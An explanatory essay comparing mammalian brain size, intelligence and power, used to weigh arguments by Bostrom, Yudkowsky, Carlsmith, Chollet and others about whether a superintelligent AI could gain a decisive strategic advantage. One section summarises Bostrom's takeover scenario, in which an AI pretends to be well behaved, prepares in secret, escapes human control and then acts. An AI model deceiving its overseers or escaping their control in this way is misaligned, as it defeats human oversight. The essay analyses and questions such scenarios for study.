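# Brain size, intelligence and power: how far cognitive capacity becomes control over the world

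## The question and the terms it needs

Biologists have long studied how brain size relates to intelligence. The relation between intelligence and power has become a pressing question in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers expect machines that think far better than people and infer that such machines could take control of the world. Animals are an obvious test of that reasoning, because mammalian brains range from less than a tenth of a gram to more than nine kilograms. Humans now largely decide what happens to other species, though their brains are much smaller than the largest.

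Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, quotes Aristotle's remark that humans have the largest brain in proportion to their size, and calls it not entirely accurate. In the nineteenth century the anatomist Paul Broca, who believed that heavier brains think better, weighed brains and ranked ethnic groups, sexes and professions by the results. Scientists have long since discarded those rankings, but a milder form of the intuition survives, that a species with more brain ought to be more able and a more able species more powerful. A comparison of just six mammals is enough to cast doubt on this.

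| Species | Brain mass | Body mass | Brain as share of body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm whale | up to 9,200 g | tens of tonnes | below 0.1% |
| Orca | 6,215 g | a few tonnes | roughly 0.1–0.3% |
| African elephant | 4,927 g | 3,185 kg | 0.15% |
| Human | 1,300–1,400 g | 70 kg | about 2% |
| Tree shrew | 3.3 g | 130 g | 2.5% |
| Mouse | 0.5 g | 35 g | 1.4% |

The human and elephant rows come from *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)*, which compares pigs with other mammals. Mahon gives the brain masses of the sperm whale and the mouse. The orca brain belonged to one adult female examined in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019). Individuals vary a good deal, and *Methodology and Neuromarkers for Cetaceans’ Brains* (Sacchini, Herráez and colleagues, 2022) puts the orca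 record at 9,300 g, slightly above the sperm whale's. The whale body masses are only order-of-magnitude figures, which is enough here because any plausible adult weight leaves the ratio far below the human one.

Humans rank fourth of six on raw brain size. Their ratio of brain to body weight is lower than that of the tree shrew, a small squirrel-like mammal close to the primates, though by much less than popular accounts suggest. Wnuk (2014), in *Does having a bigger brain make you smarter?*, repeats a common figure of 10% for the tree shrew. Zhu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *An anatomical and connectivity atlas of the tree shrew brain*, scanned eleven of the animals and found a brain volume of about 3,252 cubic millimetres. At roughly a gram per cubic centimetre, and with the 130 g body weight they use for the species, the ratio is 2.5%. Mahon gives up to 10% for true shrews, which are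 a different family. This also looks high for the species in *Effects of Brain Size on Adult Neurogenesis in Shrews*, one of which had a 0.21 g brain in a 13.5 g body, or 1.6%.

Correcting the exaggeration does not put humans on top. The largest ratio among the 115 species that Steinhausen, Zehl and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis of Brain-Mass Correlations in Eutherian Mammals*, compared was 3.6%, in the southern flying squirrel, and the smallest was 0.007%, in the blue whale. Humans stood at about 2%, next to the house mouse at 1.9%. (The mouse figure moves with the weight of the mouse. Half a gram of brain is 1.4% of a 35 g animal and 1.9% of a 26 g one.)

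Small animals do well on the ratio for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. Organs change size with the body in a regular way, which biologists call allometric scaling and usually write as a power law. For their 115 species Steinhausen and colleagues fitted

brain mass = 0.0951 × (body mass)^0.688, with both masses in grams.

Because the exponent is below 1, brain mass increases more slowly than body mass. On this line, an animal ten times as heavy as another has a brain about five times as heavy, so its brain-to-body ratio is about half. A mouse enlarged to 70 kg along the same slope would have a brain of about 93 g, or 0.13% of its body mass. A human brain is many times heavier than that, even though the mouse and human ratios in the table are nearly equal. Some large animals are close to the trend for their group, while others are far from it. *Cellular Composition of the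 Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports a cortex and cerebellum of about the mass expected for a non-primate mammal of that size. Ridgway and colleagues, however, found that an orca's brain was three times as heavy as that of a Cuvier's beaked whale of very similar body size. The encephalization quotient (EQ) measures this departure from the trend by dividing a species' actual brain mass by the mass expected for its body. Humans have the highest EQ, but that ranking doesn't establish whether EQ measures anything about thinking.

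Brain weight also doesn't show what a brain contains. A gorilla and an ox both have brains of about 500 g, as Mahon points out, but they behave differently, while crows and their relatives manage sophisticated behaviour with brains of 6 to 15 g. Neurons carry the brain's signals, and other cells, called glia, support them. The location of the neurons matters because awareness, planning and reasoning depend most closely on the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain. The cerebellum is a densely packed structure at the back. *Co‐evolution of cerebral and cerebellar expansion in cetaceans* (Muller and Montgomery, 2019) describes it as filtering sensory information, controlling movement and contributing to cognition, and reports that it contains most of the brain's neurons. In the African elephant, it contains 97.5% of them, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*.

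Muller and Montgomery argue that if evolution can enlarge one part of a brain without enlarging the others to match, total size becomes a poor guide for comparing distant groups, as the table does. They think whales and primates may be such a case. Counting cells instead of weighing tissue might help, but Ridgway and colleagues caution that a whale neuron and a human neuron may not do the same amount of work. Brain size is easier to compare among close relatives. A chimpanzee's brain weighs 382 g and no nonhuman great ape's exceeds about 600 g, so the simple theory correctly ranks humans first among primates.

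### Two returns

Even if we could infer intelligence perfectly from a brain, we would still not know what that intelligence is good for. The claim that a bigger brain means more power combines two relations, and one can hold without the other. The cognitive return on brain size is how much cognitive ability a larger brain brings. Cognitive ability, or intelligence, here means how well a mind learns, plans and solves problems across many kinds of task. The practical return on cognitive ability is how much practical power comes with a rise in cognitive ability. Practical power is the ability to change one's surroundings as one intends.

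In proportional terms the two multiply:

(% more power per % more brain) = (% more ability per % more brain) × (% more power per % more ability).

Knowing how much power rises with brain size does not tell us how much ability rises with brain size, or how much power rises with ability. Suppose that, across some group of animals, 10% more brain goes with 20% more power. The larger brain might be 20% more able, with power rising in proportion, or it might be only 2% more able, with each 1% of ability adding 10% to power. The difference matters for forecasts about machines because, in the second case, a slight lead in ability would bring a large gain in power, however the machine came by that lead. The whale puzzle has the same two possible explanations. Whales may have gained less intelligence from their brains than the weight suggests, or they may have plenty of intelligence but little they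 can do with it.

The distinction comes from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated a cognitive return on brain size from a fitness return on cognition. Fitness in biology means reproductive success, which can be only loosely related to intelligence. Yudkowsky's example is John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, who had one child.

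The same example shows why fitness cannot stand in for practical power. Von Neumann's work on computers and nuclear weapons changed the world far more than a large family would have. Conversely, chickens number in the billions because people breed them, but they have no practical power. Fitness is still some evidence of power, because for most of human evolution, an ancestor who was better at getting food and avoiding predators probably left more descendants. But natural selection could only favor uses of intelligence that existed at the time, which did not include smelting metal.

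Yudkowsky uses the fossil record and the brain's energy needs to reason about the two returns. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking brought no further benefit, perhaps because human ancestors could already outwit every deer, the brain should shrink and use less energy. The same would happen if extra neurons no longer added much thinking. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* to roughly 1,350 or more in modern humans, on Mahon's figures. Yudkowsky concludes that larger brains were still adding ability and that the added ability was still beneficial.

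This seems right, though, as he grants, it gives only the direction of the returns, not their size. Part of the growth also has a rival explanation. Mahon describes proposals that meat, marrow and later cooking gave mothers more energy for their offspring's brains, perhaps with large brains as a by-product. More energy would let brains grow even if the benefit of each added gram had stayed the same.

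Differences among living people are evidence only about the cognitive return on brain size, and they suggest that extra volume alone adds little to intelligence. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, which would account for some 9% of the variation, and he warns that childhood nutrition or disease could produce it. Mahon thinks the normal human range of 1,100 to 1,800 g has no functional significance, since people with quite different brain sizes can have similar abilities. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a correlation that weak would be nearly invisible in comparisons between individuals.

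### Ranking minds on one scale

Estimating either return requires measuring an animal's cognitive ability. *The Naked Mole-Rat* acknowledges that intelligence is hard to define or quantify even within one species. Comparing species is harder still, because performance on every test also depends on the animal's body. An animal may fail to open a box because it doesn't understand the latch or because it has no fingers.

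*Evolution of Consciousness* raises the more radical objection that it is a fallacy to picture evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species is well adapted to its own habitat, and the moon landing does not make the others failed humans. This is a persuasive argument against treating animals as unfinished people, but a much weaker one against narrower comparisons. Researchers can test whether chimpanzees learn a new rule in fewer trials than capuchin monkeys, regardless of which species is better suited to its forest. Combining many such results into an overall score is difficult because a species that does better on spatial memory may do worse on imitation, and nothing in biology determines how much each should count.

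Using brain measures to judge intelligence also risks circular reasoning. EQ is 2.4 to 4.8 for capuchin monkeys but only 1.5 to 3 for chimpanzees and gorillas. Mahon counts this against EQ because researchers often consider the apes more able, a judgement based on behaviour. Behaviour is therefore the standard, and brain measures are attempts to predict it. Where behavioural tests are scarce, as they are for sperm whales, a ranking by brain anatomy is hard to check.

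We can think of cognitive ability as a profile of performance across many tasks. We can then safely call one mind more intelligent than another if it does better on nearly all of them, but the comparison is open to dispute if each does better on some.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Yudkowsky quotes, described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The current standard definition of a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Neither definition needs a common unit of intelligence, because the machine outperforms humans on each task separately. Estimating how much power a given lead would bring does require such a unit.

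Good also expected such a machine to design better machines, which would design better ones still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". That is a claim about how cognitive ability might grow. The strongest claim about what that ability could accomplish uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The advantage is relative, so it depends on what everyone else can do, including people with capable machines of their own. The term does not cover how the winner would behave. Yudkowsky remarks that whether an AI's gaining great power would be good or bad depends on its goals.

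Superintelligence refers to cognitive ability, while decisive strategic advantage refers to practical power. The first leads to the second only if the practical return on cognitive ability is high enough. Humans as a species arguably have such an advantage over elephants, but a single unarmed person facing an elephant does not, even though the difference in intelligence is the same. People who accept both points still draw different conclusions about machines.

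Some people think a large enough gap in intelligence is decisive, because the more intelligent side will find ways to gain power that the other cannot foresee or block. Others think human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and tools built up over generations, so a brilliant mind on its own would have very little power. A third group sees thinking as one input among several, and expects more thinking to achieve little wherever time, data, materials or permission runs short.

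## The view that a large gap in intelligence is decisive

Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, yet people decide how much forest chimpanzees keep. Many of those who expect a superintelligence to be decisive start from this comparison and argue roughly as follows.

1. Humans dominate chimpanzees and gorillas.
2. The cause is a difference in cognitive ability.
3. AI systems could exceed humans in cognitive ability by as much as humans exceed other apes, or by more.
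4. Therefore AI systems could dominate humans.

Few people dispute the first premise, and the third is a forecast about technology. Most of the disagreement about power concerns the second premise and an unstated assumption that a gap of this size would have the same effect above the human level. If extra cognitive ability gave much less practical advantage above that level, all three premises could be true and the conclusion still false.

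The best-known version of this view is Bostrom's. The Oxford Martin School's page for his book *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes him: "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains." The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom expects that human fate would likewise depend on a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence. He says only that such a machine "could" become very powerful, and adds that humans have the advantage of making the first move.

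Bostrom also argues that slightly better mental faculties made humans successful by letting them transmit culture better, so much greater intelligence should bring extreme power. The researcher Katja Grace summarises this argument in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on his book, but doubts the last step. If humans succeeded because of culture, the key improvement may have been in storing and communicating information, and a machine would need to be better at that in particular.

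Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is more cautious. Carlsmith cites Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider as signs that humans control their environment as no other species does. He attributes this control to a loose cluster of abilities, including planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, "employed in the context of the culture and technology we inherit and create". But he calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species also has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation of it. Finally, he notes that people can shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. This last point is more relevant to what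 a powerful machine would do than to whether it would be powerful.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single AI system to take over. In a talk in September 2025, he noted that no individual human has taken over the world and that humans never coordinated against chimpanzees, yet humans hold most of the power. A population of AI systems that traded and fought with one another could likewise end up with most of it. When a listener objected that humans never rose up against the chimpanzees in one event, Carlsmith agreed that the analogy has "tons of limitations". He also admitted that people tend to pass too quickly over the step from ability to power, which is complicated because the world will by then contain other AI systems, some of them perhaps on humanity's side.

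Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), take this view furthest. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. They cite the Spanish conquistadors as people who turned a relatively small lead into dominance. They also expect the machine's lead to be large. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire at most about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to reproduce each neural spike, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This is an estimate of the speed the hardware permits, not of how well such a mind would think.

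*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the same site, defends the second premise. More or less the same genes that let human brains chip handaxes later produced brains that invented guns and nuclear reactors, while bees, whose brains are specialised for hives, can't build dams. This is good evidence that human ability is general, but weaker evidence that ability brings power without much else, because people had those genes for a very long time before they had reactors.

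The three versions also differ in tone. Yudkowsky and Soares title their chapter on the step from intelligence to power (chapter 6) "We'd Lose". In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. His estimate combines six premises, including that someone builds such systems and that their goals go wrong, so it doesn't show how much he doubts the step to power on its own.

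### Where the claim about power enters

Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage has more steps than the gorilla comparison. *Superintelligence 8* outlines a scenario in which an AI first becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It then acquires some or all of six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be well behaved and escaping human control if it has to. Finally, it carries out its plan openly. The AI need not start with every skill, because one that was very good at AI research could build its own social skills.

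Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Given that definition, we should expect a system with several superpowers to win. The contestable claim is that one system could reach that level in, say, hacking, when everyone else has security teams and AI systems too.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) separates Bostrom's argument into eight propositions. Few of them concern power itself.

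| | Proposition, shortened | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system intelligent enough relative to others has a decisive strategic advantage and determines the fate of the world | Power |
| 2 | An intelligence explosion makes that advantage likely | Growth and power |
| 3 | Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance | Growth |
| 4 | A system that works on itself applies more optimization power as it gets smarter, so growth accelerates if recalcitrance is low | Growth |
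| 5 | Any intelligent system will seek more intelligence as a means to its other goals | Goals |
| 6 | A machine's goals are unlikely to match human values | Goals |
| 7 | Recalcitrance is probably lower for machines than for humans | Growth |
| 8 | Exponential growth in intelligence is an explosion and leads to a decisive strategic advantage | Growth and power |

Optimization power here means the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance means the system's resistance to improvement. If I is intelligence and recalcitrance is a constant k, the model is

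dI/dt = (αI + β) / k,

where αI is the system's own effort and β is everyone else's. Intelligence then grows exponentially. Benthall's objection is that recalcitrance may itself rise with intelligence, because a system makes the easy improvements first. If it rises linearly, the growth rate settles towards a constant and there is no explosion. He adds that better prediction depends on better data, which a system can't get by rewriting its own code.

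Benthall provisionally accepts the first proposition as beyond the scope of his paper, although it is the one that links intelligence to control of the world. His objection to explosive growth doesn't refute it, because a system that improved steadily would still reach any given level eventually. Slower growth would, however, give other people more time to build comparable systems, which could reduce the first system's relative advantage. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* also treats the claim about power as a separate premise, called "Superpower". According to this premise, the machine would have the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resources on Earth. The physical means are an extra assumption, because a lead in intelligence doesn't by itself include factories or armies.

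Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) discussed how fast a lead would have to open up to be decisive, using the example of a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose 10,000-fold, it would be doing ten trillion dollars' worth of work, which was then roughly an eighth of world output. After a 1,000-fold rise, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. One participant argued that the team needn't outproduce the world, because it could steal resources or aim only at the armies that could stop it. The point about targets is fair, but it makes the outcome depend on how well those armies have prepared. Another participant replied that theft would work only if the team were better at it than the rest of the world. This participant thought very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise,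 but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider an advantage held by a state. They distinguish a lead that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" that removes it. AI might help a state locate every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or shoot down whatever an enemy fired back. But they expect rivals to sabotage the effort before anyone gets that far, by degrading training runs or even striking data centres, and they consider this relatively easy. The saboteurs don't have to match the intelligence of the system they are attacking, and they have a chance to interrupt its development that chimpanzees never had with human evolution.

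### The argument from hominid brain growth

The ape comparison uses only living species, but Yudkowsky adds evidence from the growth of brains in extinct human ancestors. His argument relies on a principle from economics.

An animal has a limited supply of energy, which it can spend on any organ. Suppose that one more unit spent on the immune system would add more to its reproductive success than one more unit spent on the brain. Individuals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would then leave more descendants, and the species would shift in that direction until the difference disappeared. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, therefore,

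extra fitness per extra unit of energy in the brain ≈ extra fitness per extra unit of energy in the immune system.

Suppose that better mental algorithms evolve, as in Yudkowsky's example of a brain that can do the same work on less energy. Each unit of brain becomes more productive, which favours a larger brain. But the animal can also think more than it could before, so additional thinking may be worth less to it. If that loss of value outweighs the gain in productivity, the brain shrinks. The brain can instead grow, as in what economists call the Jevons paradox, where more efficient lighting may lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total. Human brains grew to between three and four times the size of a chimpanzee's, from which Yudkowsky infers that the returns on additional thinking did not diminish sharply.

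He gives the argument in words, but a simple model shows how sharp "sharply" would have to be. Let a brain using energy E do an amount of thinking C = a × g(E), where a is the quality of its algorithms, and let B(C) be the fitness benefit. The return on a little more brain energy is

a × g′(E) × B′(C).

Better algorithms raise this return only if B′(C) falls by a smaller percentage than a rises. If the benefit is logarithmic, so that every doubling of thinking adds the same amount of fitness, brain size doesn't change. The brain shrinks if the benefit flattens out faster than a logarithm and grows if it flattens out more slowly. The growth of hominid brains therefore suggests that the benefit flattened out more slowly, provided that better algorithms caused the growth. Meat and cooking would also have enlarged the brain by making energy easier to obtain, whatever the shape of the benefit.

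Yudkowsky thinks that algorithms also improved, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. If merely enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. This argument is plausible but indirect, since fossils preserve the volume of a skull but not the algorithms the brain used.

He supports the conclusion with a result from population genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If each further improvement to the brain had added much less fitness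 than the last, evolution would have become extremely slow.

Yudkowsky concedes that the result is only qualitative. Algorithms improved as brains grew, so the growth provides very little evidence about what more tissue would have done alone. The result does count against the idea that human thought required a hundredfold larger brain even after millions of years of better algorithms. He also doesn't think a fourfold increase sets a ceiling on the returns. Large heads make childbirth difficult, which could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size even if it would bring enormous intelligence. But some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Yudkowsky infers that selection for brain size has not been strong in recent evolution, and allows that the returns may have levelled off.

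A larger gap between this argument and the conclusion about machines is that the equilibrium equates gains in fitness, not gains in practical power. Yudkowsky mentions runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter. Slightly smarter individuals would then have many more descendants without having more control over the world. He accepts that, to the extent this happened, the hominid record would lead us to overestimate how much extra intelligence would help a machine working on a scientific problem.

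### An argument from one case

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ape argument has a sample size of one. Many other pairs of species of differing intelligence live side by side. Chimpanzees share their habitat with leopards and sometimes with lions, and these cats kill them fairly often. Chimpanzees also haven't radically reshaped the environment for their own purposes. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others or stays safe from them.

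The computer scientist Ernest Davis had made a similar objection, based on brain size, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom treats the step from ape to human as a small increase in brain size that had a spectacular effect on power. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

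The leopards are better evidence than the elephant. An elephant's brain is far larger than a mouse's, but Davis says there is no useful measure of intelligence across animals, so it is unclear how much the two differ in ability. Few would deny that chimpanzees are better problem-solvers than leopards. The fact that leopards kill chimpanzees proves little by itself, since lions kill people too. But the chimpanzees never had control over the leopards' fate, which counts against a simple rule that the smarter species wins.

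MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers that differences between mammals are a poor guide to machines. A machine could copy itself and edit its own design, and it might run far faster than any brain. At a million times human speed, a group of artificial scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years' worth in three months. Davis had said that running faster only saves time, and MIRI replies that saving time on that scale is the worry. (It grants that a breakthrough which required a huge particle accelerator would have to wait for someone to build one.)

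This is a reasonable answer to Davis, but if brains and computers differ so much that the gap between elephants and mice is weak evidence about machines, then the gap between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence too. MIRI still uses the chimpanzees for a more modest purpose, to show that a species can have a decisive advantage without being all-powerful. One case is enough to show that, but not to establish how much power a further gain in intelligence would bring. Claims about that must rest mostly on arguments about speed and copying, which don't depend on the comparison with apes.

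A comment under the LessWrong post uses the Hawk-Dove game to suggest why a cleverer animal might fail to displace a duller one. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the game in 1973 to explain why rivals such as stags often give way without a serious fight. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. Hawks always fight and doves back down. When two hawks fight, the loser is injured and loses C. If C is greater than V, the population settles with a share V/C of hawks. With a resource worth 2 and an injury that takes away 10, one animal in five is a hawk and doves remain the majority. When a clash would badly harm both sides, a player who has visibly committed to not giving way can beat a cleverer one who is still free to choose.

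Deterrence protects the weaker side only while it can still do serious damage. The threat to sabotage a rival's data centres depends on that ability, and a decisive strategic advantage for the rival would remove it. Chimpanzees can't deter humans in this way, because humans would lose almost nothing in a fight with them.

If the animal pairs count as evidence, practical power must rise steeply somewhere between chimpanzees and humans. If it rose smoothly with intelligence, chimpanzees would have some visible part of the control that humans have. The LessWrong post therefore proposes a qualitative divide, with animals on the smarter side winning against those on the other. Its author thinks a similar divide could separate humans from future AI, but sees no reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

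Yudkowsky argues that returns to intelligence probably did not fall off sharply, because only one species dominates through it. If each step in cognitive evolution had been much harder than the last, the leading species should have slowed down and others should have nearly caught up. By contrast, millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by having far better poison than the rest. But this inference is weaker than it looks because a species that gets ahead can also hold back or eliminate its closest competitors, and the other hominids, which would have been the runners-up, are extinct.

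Yudkowsky is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed qualitative thresholds, but he is extremely sceptical that all the important ones lie in the past. One candidate for a final threshold is generality. Humans can grasp concepts that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven, and perhaps any mind past that threshold can think whatever is thinkable. Yudkowsky's counterexample is that some people probably can't understand linear algebra. Given endless paper and patience, they could carry out by hand every step of a simulation of John von Neumann and still not understand linear algebra themselves. What a mind can understand therefore varies even among humans, and could presumably extend beyond what any human understands.

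It is harder to say whether a greater capacity for abstraction would bring more power. Yudkowsky acknowledges that every future technology people can imagine seems to be within the human capacity for abstraction, but people can hardly list the technologies they can't imagine.

Commenters on the LessWrong post offer other candidates for the divide. One is the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, for which a bow and arrow might be enough, and another is shelter and stored food. The most popular candidate, the accumulation of knowledge over generations, is also the hardest to reconcile with the ape argument. One commenter reasons that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI could accumulate it faster than humans but could never be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees.

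## The view that power comes from shared knowledge and tools

People who hold this view think humans dominate chimpanzees mainly because humans share knowledge and tools, and only partly because each human has a better brain. An engineer today has roughly the same brain as someone who lived 10,000 years ago, but can do far more because other people have since worked out metallurgy, algebra and electricity. If they are right, the comparison with chimpanzees is much weaker evidence about what a machine with a better brain could do.

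### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made this case in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he describes as starting from a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems in general. He thinks the idea treats intelligence as a brain in a jar, which someone could improve indefinitely without changing anything around it.

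Chollet asks whether a newly made human brain, placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. A human brain has built-in expectations about its body, such as hands that grab and eyes on a moving head, and he thinks it could not begin to control a human body without them. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus.

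A human brain also needs a culture. Chollet points to feral children, who he says can no longer acquire language when they return to society, and to gifted people of 10,000 years ago, who probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", he writes. He infers that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. He adds that people with very high IQs don't gain power in proportion to their IQs. Improving the brain alone is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory whose other machines run at the old speed. In the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but expects each improvement to make another part of the system the bottleneck.

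Yudkowsky grants that the part of the brain that controls movement might never adapt to an octopus body. But he argues that people could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot through a console with simple controls, just as they learned to drive cars and fly planes. They could even use Keras to work out how the arms should move. This is a good reply because it shows that the thought experiment tests only a narrow part of human ability. It also partly supports Chollet's view, since the console, the car and Keras are all products of a culture.

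Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. For example, suppose a coin has landed heads twice and every possible sequence of three flips is equally likely. Only heads-heads-heads and heads-heads-tails fit, so no rule can predict the third flip better than a guess. Under the same assumption, even a thousand heads in a row would not help predict the next flip.

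Yudkowsky's answer is that the real world has patterns. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely and then learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails,

probability that the next flip is heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about 67%. A rule that always answers 73% does slightly better on a coin with that bias but terribly on one that lands heads 7% of the time, while Laplace's rule learns either bias. But if the coin repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, whereas a person soon predicts each flip almost with certainty. Some minds can therefore be more general than others in any world with patterns, even if none is best in every conceivable world. This answers the objection based on the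 theorem, but it doesn't tell us how much more general than a human a machine could be.

Some researchers still hold a weaker version of Chollet's premise. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether human intelligence is truly general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad ability from excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test. Even if both are right, a machine with a wide enough collection of special abilities could still be powerful.

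Yudkowsky's favourite reply to Chollet is to ask why the same reasoning doesn't prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee also has a body, an environment and companions, and the parts of its brain also have to coordinate. This reply works against any argument that an animal's surroundings set a fixed limit on its intelligence. It is weaker against the argument about culture, because Chollet can say that culture put humans ahead. The fact that humans build rockets doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from brains and how much from accumulated knowledge, so here Yudkowsky only shifts the burden of proof back to Chollet. He can fairly insist that some change in the brain had to come first, since chimpanzees don't learn physics even when they live near people who know it.

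His argument about feral children is more successful. The visual part of the brain also develops badly if a child sees nothing in its early years, but nobody concludes that sight is stored in the surroundings. Nearly all children grow up with light and with other people, so natural selection did not favor brains that could develop without them. Feral children are evidence that a human brain needs contact with other people to develop, but not of how much of its ability comes from that contact.

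Chollet is right that even a very general learner needs experience before it is good at a particular task. Yudkowsky agrees, but argues that it may not need much. An AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days instead of three decades. His best evidence comes from the board game Go. Human masters learn from stronger players and a large store of recorded games, and even the most talented person could not reinvent all that knowledge alone and beat a professional. The program AlphaGo also started from human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any, played against itself for three days and far surpassed human players.

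The logical point is correct, but it shows only that Chollet hasn't established a large requirement, not that the requirement is small. AlphaGo Zero is evidence of a small one, though for a task whose rules a computer can simulate perfectly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast such games with driving. Self-driving cars also improved through a loop in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. The loop took more than two decades instead of a few hours, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slowness reflects how poorly current machines use data. That seems right, and it means that learning to drive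 needn't take a machine two decades, though even an efficient learner would still need a way to get experience of roads.

Chollet argues that human intelligence is mostly outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions, and that this larger system has long been improving itself. In his view, a single AI would be one more contributor to it. Yudkowsky replies that a machine could use external tools much faster than people do, with a direct connection to its own programmable hardware, and that people pool their thinking badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game against thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four strong players, and he won. The game suggests that combining many people's thinking is inefficient, but it is poor evidence against the importance of shared knowledge, because Kasparov had learned from generations of other players.

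Yudkowsky also imagines running AI researchers' minds a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up fiftyfold rather than a thousandfold, because the researchers would have to wait for their computations. Even with that bottleneck, the increase would be enormous.

Chollet restated his position in March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools. Smith doubts this because, he argues, people can only find patterns that an individual can grasp, however good their tools, and they have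 to explain those patterns to one another in words.

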